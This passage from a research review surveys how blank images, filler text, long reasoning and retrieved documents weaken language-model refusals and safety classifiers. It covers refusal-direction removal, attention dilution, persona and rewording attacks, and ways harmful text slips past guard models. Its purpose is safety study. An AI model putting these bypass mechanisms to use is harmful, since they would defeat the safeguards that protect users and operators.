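These results and the pilot's can both be right, because reasoning about a request differs from reasoning about something else. When the harmful aim is hidden in fragments, the model needs to reason about the request to recognise it, so more effort makes the model more likely to notice the harm. More reasoning about an unrelated puzzle doesn't help it do this.

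That distinction doesn't explain why reasoning also lowered refusal in the pilot and the Qwen3 experiments, neither of which included a puzzle. When a request is openly harmful, more reasoning can reveal little about it and may mostly serve to plan an answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives some support for this. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, most leading models rarely produced harmful reasoning, but when a model's reasoning did become harmful, its answer usually became less safe too.

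The choice of models may also explain some of the conflict. Fu and colleagues varied the effort in only two models, both from the gpt-oss family, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that refused more with reasoning in the tests by Ri and colleagues. It also refused more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues didn't measure how effort affects refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement they saw could be a general increase in strictness. Running the same effort comparison on Qwen3 models would help settle the conflict.

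### Distraction and ordinary accuracy

Irrelevant text also makes models worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models questions from 11 datasets, alone or with one of three distractors: a random document, a random chat history, or a text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The models only had to read the distractors. On a set of hard science questions, a random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy from 84.4% to 72.0% and gpt-oss-120b's from 78.2% to 75.3%.

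The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 80%, but this is based on a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. The model with that drop, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored below 1% on one of the 11 tests when given a distractor that resembled the question. Its ordinary average across the 11 tests falls by about 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors can bypass a model's guardrails, but their evidence doesn't support this because the tests they group under "alignment" contain no harmful requests. Those tests cover social bias and how a model describes its own awareness and wish to survive. As an example, Lee and colleagues cite a fall in Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the bias test from 94.0% to 60.5%, but that fall came from distractors that resembled the question. The score was 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random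 chat histories.

In their analysis of reasoning length, models reasoned more and became less accurate as the distractor more closely resembled the question, but longer distractors didn't lead to longer output. Long reasoning can therefore be a symptom of confusion, so if a model reasons at length and then answers a harmful request, the length didn't necessarily cause the failure. The pilot on s1-32B avoids this problem because the researchers set the length themselves.

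Being able to reason doesn't seem to protect a model from distraction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate (66.5%) than those with no reasoning mode (44.3%). But the passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points whether or not a model could reason.

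*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar effect with images, with reasoning models generally mentioning irrelevant details more often than the base models they came from. The difference also appeared among wrong answers alone, where the models often treated the irrelevant detail as evidence.

Distraction is much weaker with other models and tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including gpt-oss-20b and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, still made no errors with 128. DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 rules. Neither size nor reasoning ability reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

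### Is weaker refusal a case of distraction?

A model has to notice harm before it can refuse a harmful request, and a text that interferes with its work on science questions might also interfere with noticing harm. If models answer by default and refuse only when they notice something wrong, they will answer harmful requests when they miss the harm. Distraction would then lower refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky. In signal detection terms, this would look like a higher refusal threshold, so a change in c (the threshold) with a steady d' (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones) doesn't rule out distraction.

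Of the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested with padding, Grok 4 Fast fits this explanation, because its refusals and task performance fell sharply together. GPT-4.1-nano doesn't fit it, because it got worse at the tasks but refused more. The models that became stricter with a blank image don't fit it either.

Refusal can also weaken while a model's other abilities hold up or improve. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers, though most of them got better at mathematics. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones scattered through the text in the same way. With 64,000 tokens of text and the most demanding arrangement of fragments, gpt-oss-20b could still find and combine the fragments to work out the harmless aim every time, but it gave safe responses to only 40% of the harmful ones.

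Distraction is therefore a plausible cause when a model's refusals and ordinary performance both decline, as Grok's did, but much less plausible when only refusals decline.

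## What happens inside the model?

Refusal rates alone can't show why an accompanying input makes a model refuse less. There could be several reasons, such as distraction or a higher threshold for refusing. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes between input and answer, and change them to see whether refusal changes too. This work suggests that a blank image can act at the end of the input, after the model has processed the request. Long reasoning seems to weaken refusal in a different way.

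### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

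Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. For each layer and token position, they computed

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

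This gave many candidates. The researchers tested them on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best with little change to the model's other behaviour.

A difference between averages might only accompany refusal without causing it, so they also intervened. To remove the direction from an activation x, they computed

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ measures how strongly the activation points along it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer after the direction was removed. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

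*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different refusal direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals caused by an unclear question or a missing ability. Steering a model along any of these directions still produces the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The refusal direction is therefore a useful measure of safety refusals, but it may miss cases where the model declines only because a blank picture shows nothing.

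### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

The harmful instructions in these experiments were also the ones that the models refused, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) told the two apart using harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

The researchers then compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole input. The latter token belongs to the chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model answered lay closer to other harmful instructions than to harmless ones. At the last token of the input, they grouped by whether the model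 refused. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or a refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish the directions' effects, the researchers asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible replies. For a harmless instruction, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

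The result for the refusal direction is less convincing than the one for harmfulness. A reader of the researchers' online post pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. In that case, it would favour "No" even if it had also changed the model's judgement of the request.

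The two directions can be almost unrelated. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training that links the two signals, found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers.

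They also found that successful attacks could weaken either signal without weakening the other. One attack, which asked the model to adopt a persona, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Another, which reworded the request, lowered only the harmfulness signal. That signal came back while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

If a harmless picture accompanying a harmful request lowers the harmfulness signal, the model has become worse at recognising the harm. If the picture lowers only the refusal signal, the model still recognises the harm but is less likely to refuse.

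### The tokens after the request

The template tokens that follow a request are the same for every request, yet refusal depends heavily on them. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They compared harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and measured how much the last input token attended to the instruction and to the template. On harmful instructions, some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, shifted from the instruction towards the template.

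To test whether the template tokens affect refusal, Leong and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful instruction, replaced its activations at chosen positions with those from a harmless instruction, and measured

effect = P(model complies, with replacement) − P(model complies, without replacement)

Replacing the activations at the template tokens had a larger effect than replacing those at the instruction. The models seem to summarize the request in the template tokens and then rely on that summary to decide whether to refuse.

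Zhao, Huang and colleagues similarly found that removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse the same harmful instructions much less often. These tokens come at the end of the input, so when processing them the model can use information from an attached image or document as well as from the request.

Models that reason before answering have more time to switch between refusing and complying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that holding the reasoning text fixed made the outcome vary much less, so the outcome isn't always settled before the reasoning starts. But Ri and colleagues could often predict it from the activation at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% in the four models, where guessing would give 50%. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

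Both findings can be right. The end of the input may make one outcome much more likely, and the reasoning may then determine the outcome in cases that remain uncertain.

### Three explanations

An accompanying input could change refusal in at least three ways.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The request gets a smaller share of the model's attention | Refusals fall as the input grows, and matched filler has much the same effect as an image |
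| Decision shift | The model processes the request as before, but the final step towards refusing or answering moves | The refusal signal changes and the harmfulness signal doesn't, and refusals can rise or fall |
| Unfamiliar input | Refusal training didn't cover requests with this kind of addition | The effect depends on how developers trained the model, and suitable training removes it |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, gaps in training could make a model vulnerable to dilution or a decision shift when it processes a particular input.

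### How dilution would work

An attention head gives each token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into shares:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The shares always add up to 1, so any attention that goes to an added token comes at the expense of the others.

Suppose a request has 30 tokens, each with a value of 10 for exp(s), and the input has 100 other tokens with a value of 1 each. The request gets 300/400, or 75%, of the attention. Suppose also that the refusal signal is 8 times this share for a harmful request and 4 times for a harmless one that sounds risky, and that the model refuses when the signal is above 2. The table shows what happens when somebody adds neutral tokens with a value of 1 each. All the numbers are invented.

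| Tokens added | Share for the request | Signal, harmful request | Signal, harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 33% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With nothing added, the model refuses both the harmful request and the harmless one. With 500 extra tokens it answers the harmless one, and with 1,000 it answers both. The gap between the two signals shrinks from 3.0 to 0.9. If the signals still vary as much from one request to the next, the model will also be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

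Length has this effect only if the added tokens attract attention. If each had a value of 0.01 instead of 1, then 1,000 of them would lower the request's share only from 75% to 73%. A model that has learned to ignore filler could therefore process a long text with little change in refusal.

Dilution can't explain why a blank image made 10 of the 22 model settings stricter, because neutral tokens in the example can only lower the refusal signal. For refusals to rise, the image would have to add to the signal or lower the threshold.

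The exception would be a model that refuses by default and answers only when it detects signs that a request is harmless. Diluting those signs would make the model stricter, but then matched filler should tend to make it stricter too. Qwen3-VL-2B became much stricter with the image, yet the filler barely moved its threshold.

### Four tests with a blank image

Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which a blank image takes effect, using four tests.

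**Position of the image.** These models process each token using only that token and earlier ones. So if the image comes after the request, it doesn't change the activations at the request's tokens in any layer. The image came after the request in 19 of the 22 settings, and it clearly moved the refusal threshold in 14 of those 19. In those 14, the image can't have worked by changing how the model encoded the request.

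If the model encodes harmfulness at the last token of the request, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in text models, the image doesn't change that signal either. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the model's judgement of harm stays the same, and that judgement could still change at a later token. The result is also consistent with dilution, because an image after the request can take attention away from the request at the template tokens.

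Zhang and colleagues then blocked every token after the image from attending to it. They left the image in the input, so the input's length stayed the same. The table gives refusal rates as percentages.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
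| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking attention clearly undid all or part of the shift in four of the five models. The fifth, Kimi-VL, changed in the same direction, but Zhang and colleagues don't count it because the change wasn't clear on 100 requests.

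Blocking attention to the image also leaves more attention for the request. The recovery in MiMo-VL and LLaVA Clean, which both refused less with the image, therefore fits dilution as well as a decision shift. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals fell from 82 to 55 out of 100 when later tokens could no longer attend to the image. If dilution explained the image's effect, refusals should have risen, because the request would have received more attention.

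The image affected Qwen3-VL-8B across many of its layers. Blocking attention in any one of the first three groups of nine layers lowered refusals by 10 to 15 points, but blocking it in the last nine layers had no clear effect.

Two details limit what we can conclude from this test. In the LLaVA models, the image came before the request, so blocking attention to the image also changed how the model processed the request. And MiMo-VL's refusal rate on harmless requests was 10 percentage points higher with attention blocked than with text alone. The block itself may have caused this increase, or the image may have done so by shifting later tokens further along in the sequence. The image's content can't have caused it, because the block prevented that content from affecting the answer.

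**Reading the refusal signal.** Zhang and colleagues next measured the refusal signal at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They used text-only requests to work out how the signal relates to refusal, then predicted from this how much the image would change the refusal rate for harmless requests. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Actual change | Change predicted from the signal |
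|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

The signal moved in the same direction as refusal in three of the five models. For MiMo-VL it predicted about twice the actual drop in refusal, so the relation measured on text doesn't fully hold with an image. For Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed it predicted almost no change. In Kimi-VL, the signal separated refused from answered text requests very well, so a poor measure of refusal can't easily explain the result. The image must affect Kimi-VL's refusals in a way the signal doesn't capture.

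The strongest evidence that changing the activation affects refusals comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues computed the average change that the image made to the activation at the last input token, in the model's middle layer. When they added this change to the activations for 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they subtracted it from the activations for the same requests with the image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

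The image itself added 37 refusals, so this one change at a single token accounts for about half of its effect. The change was the same for every request, which is consistent with a decision shift, where the model moves towards refusal by a similar amount each time. The other half may depend on the particular request or come from other tokens and layers.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on harmful requests, because Qwen3-VL-8B already refused 97 of 100 without the image. Nobody has yet run it on a model that becomes more lenient, which is the case that matters most for harmful requests.

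Among these models, MiMo-VL with reasoning off shows the strongest evidence of dilution. It refuses less with an image, matched filler has nearly the same effect, and blocking attention restores its refusals. But the size of the effect is only loosely related to the length of the input. An image of 254 tokens raised c by 0.74, and one of 4,017 tokens raised it by 1.22. In the invented example, adding the same numbers of tokens would cut the request's share of attention to 46% and 7%, a much larger difference.

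### Safety neurons

If an image changed refusal through a separate visual safety mechanism, the text mechanism should matter less when an image is present. Li and colleagues studied ten vision-language models by looking for safety neurons, which are single numbers inside the model that help cause it to refuse. They found little sign that the text mechanism mattered less when an image was present.

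The researchers began with about a million candidate neurons per model and kept those whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They set each remaining neuron to its average value on harmless requests and counted it as a safety neuron if this reduced the chance of a refusal significantly more than the same change to control neurons did. Because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working, they held the safety neurons at their averages and searched again. The first of the three rounds found only 38% to 78% of the final total.

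Each model had between 48 and 130 text safety neurons, less than 0.01% of all its neurons. Fixing these neurons at their average values lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, across tests with no image and with seven kinds of images. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and altering them changed refusal of harmful requests by only about 1 percentage point.

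Refusal therefore depends largely on the same few text neurons whether or not an image is present. An unrelated image probably acts on this existing mechanism. Measuring whether a blank image changes the activity of these neurons would test the idea directly, but Li and colleagues didn't do this.

In some of the models, holding the neurons at their averages mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", but the models still declined in other words. The neurons may therefore control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse, and the same may be true of the refusal direction.

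### Signals that the model doesn't use

A signal that researchers can read in a model's activations may have little influence on its answer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) shows this with five models that accept speech. Foo and Lee played harmful and harmless spoken requests to each model and measured how strongly it leaned towards refusal in the first token of its answer.

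In Qwen2.5-Omni, the activations at layer 8 distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the separating direction at that layer lowered the model's lean towards refusal by only 0.10. The same operation at layer 16 lowered it by 7.10, from an average of 6.85 to just below zero. The operation had almost no effect at the point where sound enters the language model.

Part of the large effect at layer 16 arose because the harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones didn't. With more naturally worded harmless requests, the drop at layer 16 was 1.79, still far larger than at layer 8.

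A change in the first token doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction in the later layers turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers. In DeSTA2.5, another audio model, it turned none of them, even though the lean towards refusal fell by a similar amount in both models.

Foo and Lee tested spoken requests, not unrelated sounds, so their results don't show how silence or noise affects refusal. The results do suggest that this effect would depend on the language model's middle and later layers. They are also a reason to give more weight to the experiment that changed Qwen3-VL-8B's activation than to those that only measured the refusal signal.

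### Long reasoning

The best evidence for dilution comes from long reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers, and first checked that it has a refusal direction like those in ordinary chat models. When they removed the direction, the model answered 91% of harmful requests instead of 11%, and when they added it, the model answered 1% of harmless requests instead of 94%.

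They then put the same puzzle before each request and cut the model's reasoning about the puzzle to six different lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. At each length they measured

R = h · v

where h is the activation at the last input token and v is the refusal direction. R was near zero in the early layers and became pronounced only after about layer 15. For harmful requests, it fell steadily as the reasoning got longer, most of all in the late layers. For harmless requests it hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

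Zhao, Fu and colleagues call this refusal dilution. In their account, tokens that express harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal and harmless tokens weaken it, so a long stretch of harmless reasoning can push the signal below the level at which the model refuses. The results fit that account in one important way, because the signals for harmful and harmless requests moved closer together, as they do in the invented example, whereas a simple decision shift would have lowered both. But the signal for harmless requests may already have been too low to fall further.

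To see whether attention was responsible, they measured how much attention the last token of the response paid to the request and to the puzzle in the prompt:

attention ratio = (attention to the request) / (attention to the puzzle)

The ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, mainly in layers 15 to 35.

Dilution alone would leave the ratio unchanged, because the extra tokens would reduce attention to the request and to the puzzle by the same proportion. In the invented example, doubling the total in the denominator would halve both shares. A falling ratio therefore means that the model's attention shifted from the request towards the puzzle. That looks more like distraction, although dilution could be happening as well.

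Zhao, Fu and colleagues also disabled the attention heads whose attention to the request fell most as length increased. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads, and the heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in later layers. The paper gives the number of heads as 60 in its text but 6 in its figure captions, so it isn't clear how concentrated the effect is.

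The experiment shows that these heads support the refusal signal. It measured the strength of that signal and not the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the heads' loss of attention makes the model answer. It also didn't compare the reasoning with neutral text of the same length.

Ri and colleagues' finding that models settle on an outcome early also limits how widely dilution can explain weakened refusals. If every harmless token of reasoning steadily weakened refusal, the outcome should have kept drifting towards an answer. Dilution may need reasoning that is much longer than usual or about something other than the request.

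### Unfamiliar inputs

It's harder to test whether refusal training failed to cover a kind of input, because developers seldom publish all their training data. The two LLaVA checkpoints, Clean and Mixed, offer a partial test. They differ only in training, but a blank image moved refusal in opposite directions. The refusal signal accounted for most of the change in Clean and none of it in Mixed, so training seems to affect both how the image acts inside the model and which way refusal moves.

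The unfamiliar element may be the combination of any picture with an unrelated request, rather than the picture itself. The rarity of the picture alone doesn't explain the results well, because plain white images are presumably much rarer in training data than everyday photographs, yet both shifted the threshold by similar amounts in most models.

The work on template tokens suggests how such a gap could lead to a decision shift. If a model learns refusal mainly from short requests, the template tokens in its training usually summarise little besides the request. When an image comes with the request, the same tokens also carry information about the image, and the model may never have learned how that mixture should affect refusal. The outcome would then depend on incidental details of training, which could explain why closely related models move in opposite directions and would make the direction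 hard to predict for a new model without testing it.

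## Why do content filters and harm classifiers miss these inputs?

It's hard to predict how an attached picture or document will affect a new model's refusals, so an operator might rely on filters to catch what the model doesn't refuse. Checking the attachment for harmful content doesn't help because it contains none, but a filter can help a great deal if it checks the request separately from the attachment.

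### What a harmless attachment reveals

A filter that reads only the accompanying input has to infer from it whether the request is harmful. Bayes' rule gives the best possible inference from an accompanying input a:

P(harmful | a) / P(harmless | a) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × [P(a | harmful) / P(a | harmless)]

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful, given a. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the filter processes a. The second fraction is how often a comes with harmful requests divided by how often it comes with harmless ones. If a is equally common with both, this fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

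In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and a blank image accompanies 2% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Requests with a blank image | 20 | 19,980 | 0.1% |

A filter that blocked every blank image would stop 20 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, which is the same result, on average, as blocking 20,000 requests at random.

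A cleverer rule wouldn't do better. If a filter blocks input a with probability b(a), it blocks these shares of the two kinds of request:

harmful requests blocked = Σₐ P(a | harmful) × b(a)

harmless requests blocked = Σₐ P(a | harmless) × b(a)

When every accompanying input is as common with harmful requests as with harmless ones, a filter that checks only that input can't distinguish the two kinds of request, so its discrimination, d', is zero. A larger classifier or more training data can't raise d', because the accompanying input doesn't contain the necessary information.

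Attackers who learned that blank images help might send them more often. If 40% of the harmful requests came with one, 400 of the 20,380 requests with a blank image would be harmful, or about 2%. A blank image would then be evidence of harm, but 98% of the requests blocked for having one would still be harmless. Attackers could also switch to everyday photographs, which affected most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested about as much as a blank image did.

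A filter that checks both the picture and the request could detect that they are unrelated. But they are also unrelated when someone leaves an old photograph attached by mistake, so a mismatch alone is not enough to identify these inputs.

### The request is in plain sight

The harmful request is still in the input, so a filter that checks only the request catches as many harmful requests as it would without the attachment. This is a good solution for openly harmful requests, but it doesn't work in three common situations.

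**There is no such filter.** Someone who runs an open model on their own machine may rely on its trained refusal alone.

**The request is borderline.** A filter that blocked everything suspicious would also block many harmless requests, so operators leave some decisions to the model. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested one classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, that can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. On short texts, its strict setting caught 87.9% of the harmful ones and cleared 84.8% of the harmless ones, while its loose setting caught 56.5% and cleared 96.4%. Choosing the loose setting would therefore leave another 31% of the harmful texts to the model's own judgement. An irrelevant image is also most likely to affect refusal when a request is borderline.

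**The filter's input includes the added material as well as the request.** Operators have good reason to include earlier messages, because some requests are harmful only in context. For example, "How much would I need?" means little without the conversation before it. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that processes each prompt by itself and missed some prompts of this kind. Software may also combine retrieved documents and the question into one message before the filter receives it. In either case, the harmless material can change the filter's classification.

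### Verdicts that change with harmless documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often harmless documents change a classifier's verdict. The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, instructed to act as classifiers. Each classifier judged 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets twice, once with the question alone and once with the question in a RAG prompt containing five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search.

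Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (number of cases where the verdict changes) / (number of cases)

The flip rate is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing the right verdict, but it can't show whether a change was for better or worse. All 6,795 questions were harmful, so She and colleagues could also count how many changes were errors.

As input filters, the classifiers changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and about 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful questions they missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for Llama Guard 4, which newly missed roughly 22% of the questions and newly caught 2%. The two gpt-oss models missed the fewest questions and changed their verdicts less often than the Llama Guard models.

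To test output filters, She and colleagues had eight models write 54,179 answers to the RAG prompts. Each classifier judged each answer twice, once with only the question and once with the question and its documents. The two verdicts differed in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 5% to 15% for individual classifiers. A classifier's stability as an input filter didn't predict its stability as an output filter. For example, gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter.

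The answers had no ground-truth labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each classifier. They judged that 64% of the changes were from a right verdict to a wrong one. The figure was 33% for Llama Guard 3 and 80% for Llama Guard 4, though samples this small give only rough estimates.

Some of these errors were false alarms rather than missed harm. She and colleagues checked 200 changed verdicts in total, 50 of them on answers to harmless questions. Of the 200, 127 went from right to wrong, but only 107 went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the errors must have been false alarms. The documents seem to have made the output filters less reliable in both directions.

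### How much text does it take?

One document produced nearly the full flip rate. As an output filter, gpt-oss-20b changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other output filters' flip rates rose by at most 1.5 percentage points as She and colleagues added documents. Extra documents also had little effect on most of the input filters.

With more documents, some classifiers' changed verdicts were more likely to be wrong. When Llama Guard 4 served as an input filter, 55% of its changes were from right to wrong with one document and 95% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. Corrections nearly offset new errors in both classifiers when there was only one document, so a single document can make verdicts unstable without causing the full rise in missed harm.

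Some of the jump from zero documents to one may come from the prompt's instructions. The RAG prompt, which was added along with the first document, told the model to answer the question from its own knowledge and the documents. She and colleagues don't report testing that wording without documents.

The subject of the documents made only a modest difference. Compared with relevant passages, random ones caused fewer changes in three of the five input filters and more in the other two, and they lowered the flip rate in four of the five output filters by 1.4 to 2.6 points. The subject mattered much more for the answering models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested. Replacing keyword search with search by meaning reduced most flip rates, but many changes remained.

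### Do the documents make classifiers more lenient?

She and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless questions that sound risky. The input filters changed their verdicts on about 14% of the questions, but only a third of these changes were from right to wrong. Most corrected a false alarm.

The results from both sets of questions show that the documents made the input filters more likely to label a question "safe". She and colleagues call this a benign-context bias. They suggest that the classifiers may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when extra text makes them uncertain. The effect resembles a rise in the refusal threshold. If the test had used only harmless questions, the documents would have appeared to improve the filters.

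Two simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120b by about 0.5 points as an input filter and 1.5 points as an output filter, but it made gpt-oss-20b run out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate in three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But in four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

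### Harmful text in a long input

Chen, Wu and Hu studied much longer inputs, from 256 to 32,768 words. They embedded short harmful and harmless texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful texts that some of these classifiers caught.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
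|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

The average detection rate fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless texts that the classifiers correctly cleared fell by only 1.3 points, so long inputs mostly made the classifiers miss harm rather than raise false alarms. Some classifiers also stopped giving readable verdicts. WildGuard's output was unreadable for 40% of the longest inputs, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted these cases as errors. In a real service, the effect would depend on whether the software blocks or passes a request when it can't read the verdict.

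A control experiment tested whether detection fell because the input was longer or because harmful text made up less of it. Detection fell by 50.9 points when the added text was neutral, but by 17.9 points when it was copies of the harmful text. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful text's shrinking share of the input.

Their measurements inside six classifiers support this explanation. As the neutral text grew to its full length, the final token's attention to the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. When the researchers gave the classifiers only the harmful text, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, detection fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful part remained. This is better evidence of dilution than researchers have for most of the answering models.

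These results seem to conflict with She and colleagues' finding that documents beyond the first caused few extra changes. Llama Guard 3's detection fell by 28 points between 256 and 1,024 words, a range that overlaps with the lengths of the RAG prompts. The layout of the prompts may explain the difference. The RAG prompts put the question at the end and labelled it as the question, while Chen, Wu and Hu placed the harmful text at various points among the passages. Their harmful texts also came from a wider range of sources, which may have contributed. Neither study tests these explanations.

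In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found dilution in a different task. They gave three open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. The sentences came mostly from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and the lists in the main tests were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. When the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones.

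In the long lists, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones, so they weren't simply more reluctant to call anything harmful. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged too many. Llama-3, for instance, caught 89% of the hate speech, but fewer than half of the sentences it flagged were hate speech. The surrounding sentences seem to have helped the models estimate how many sentences were harmful, but not identify which ones.

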